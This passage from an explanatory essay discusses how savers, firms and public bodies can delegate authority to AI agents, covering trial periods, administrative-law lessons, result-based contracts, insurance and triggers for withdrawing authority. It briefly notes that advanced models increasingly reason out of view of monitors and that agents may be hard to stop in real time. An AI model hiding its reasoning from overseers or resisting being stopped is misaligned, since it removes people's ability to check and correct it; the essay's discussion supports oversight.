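A saver can limit losses much more easily than learn whether the agent is good. Someone with $20,000 in savings could put $1,000 in Robinhood's separate account for agents, so the most they could lose there would be 5%. But even a $5 monthly data subscription would cost 6% of that account each year, and the record would be too short to show whether the agent has any skill.

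The separate account is also a weaker barrier than it looks. An outside agent can trade only there, but according to Robinhood it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the saver's accounts. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, and that the company does not supervise or audit outside agents. That leaves only the saver to audit the agent. Approval settings also differ between products. When Robinhood (2026) launched a credit card for agents in May, approval of each purchase was opt-in, whereas approval of trades is now on by default.

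A firm can move through the stages in months. An office could have the agent process invoices in parallel with its clerks for 28 working days, long enough to build a convincing record. Parallel running works well here because the right way to handle an invoice doesn't depend on who handles it. If the agent does well, the office could let it pay invoices below $500. If those make up 80% of the invoices but 10% of the money, the agent would handle most invoices while the clerks still controlled most of the spending.

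A public body has to justify its decisions to the people they affect, even when the decisions are good on average. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but several of the lessons could apply to a benefits office or a licensing authority.

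When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give a guiding principle, and on questions of major importance it must delegate explicitly. Similarly, a public body could let an AI agent schedule inspections but leave the decision to close a hospital to people. Courts also require agencies to consider the evidence and give their real reasons, not justifications invented afterward, so a judge can check how an agency reached a technical decision even without being able to judge the decision itself. Agencies must also invite public comment on proposed rules, which can add local knowledge and legitimacy. Caputo suggests that for some decisions, AI could do the research and propose an answer, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

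The requirement to give reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI agents. Caputo hopes that monitoring an AI's reasoning could reveal more than people can learn about a human agency. But the UK AI Security Institute has since found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A public body can still check an agent's stated reasons against the evidence and test whether changing the relevant facts changes the decision.

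A public body also can't offset wrongs to some people with gains for others. Paying 1,000 people a day sooner doesn't make up for wrongly refusing benefits to ten others. Hamm and Zhang's check on each category therefore suits a public body better than a limit on total losses, because the check can require that no group of claimants does much worse than under the old procedure. Individuals would still need a way to appeal.

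### Contracts that move risk to the supplier

Principals who can't judge or absorb a risk can try to make the supplier bear it. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that specify performance requirements, a way to verify them and automatic penalties for a breach. The contracts would also protect the agent's side, for example with compensation if the buyer cancels.

One option is to pay by result. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each customer conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, and some of those customers had given up. Buyers who pay by result therefore have to check that the result is what they wanted.

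Paying a supplier by results can also reward gambling. Suppose a supplier receives 20% of any profit its trading agent makes beyond the index fund's return but pays nothing toward a shortfall. The agent makes a bet with an equal chance of finishing $10,000 ahead of the fund or $10,000 behind. Before the fee, the bet gains nothing on average, but the supplier expects to earn 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000 and the customer expects to lose the same amount. Doubling the bet doubles both figures. Because the supplier chooses the agent's training and settings, this incentive matters even if the agent doesn't want the fee.

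The solution is to make the supplier share losses too. US law allows mutual funds to pay this kind of performance fee only if the fee falls as much when the fund trails an index as it rises when the fund beats the index. Under the same terms, the supplier's expected fee from the bet would be zero.

Guarantees and insurance can turn a rare large loss into a regular payment. The firm in the earlier example has an agent with a 1-in-20 chance each year of making a $40,000 error. Its expected loss is $2,000 a year and its net advantage is $1,000. If insurance costs $2,600, the net advantage falls to $400, but a firm that could not survive a $40,000 loss should still buy it. Insurance also gives the firm less reason to check the agent, so insurers commonly make the customer pay part of each loss.

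Errors that many customers share are harder to insure. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1-in-20 annual chance of the error, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, or $2 million. If they all use one model and one flaw affects every copy, there may be no claims for 19 years and then $40 million at once. A supplier that guarantees its own agent could go bankrupt just when its customers need the money.

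Coverage may also exclude ordinary errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. A firm whose agent makes errors at the expected rate would still bear the losses from them.

### When to withdraw authority

Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons to replace an agent partway through a task. The agent may miss its performance targets, exceed its budget, fail a check or stop responding. The task or the cost of outside services may also change, or a security system may detect a harmful action. Switching agents has drawbacks too, so a small shortfall may not justify it.

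Principals should set the triggers before they have a loss to explain away. One serious error that the limits should have prevented is enough reason to stop the agent, because it shows that the limits don't work. Principals should be more patient with a run of poor ordinary results. Even if the stock-ordering agent's true advantage is $12 per order, its average over 100 orders will be below zero about 21% of the time. A trigger at −$20 would wrongly stop the agent only about 2% of the time, but half the time it would fail to stop an agent that had started losing $20 per order. A firm can use both levels, reducing the agent's share of orders at zero and stopping it at −$20.

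Some changes should return the agent to an earlier stage even if nothing has gone wrong. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm can run the new one in parallel before giving it the old one's authority. When a better default becomes available, the firm should compare the agent against it.

The right to withdraw authority from an agent is valuable only if the default still works. Suppose a faulty agent loses $50 per order on 20 orders a week. If the firm needs six weeks to bring back its old rule, the delay costs $6,000. The firm could instead keep using the rule for a random 5% of orders. Each order the agent handles is worth $6.60 to the firm, so leaving 50 orders a year to the rule costs $330. Employees stay familiar with the rule, and the firm can keep comparing the two and notice if the agent's advantage disappears.

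A saver can return to an index fund quickly, although Robinhood warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time. A saver who disables one still holds whatever it bought. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers could need months to hire and train new ones. Until then, it would have to keep using the faulty agent or stop deciding claims.
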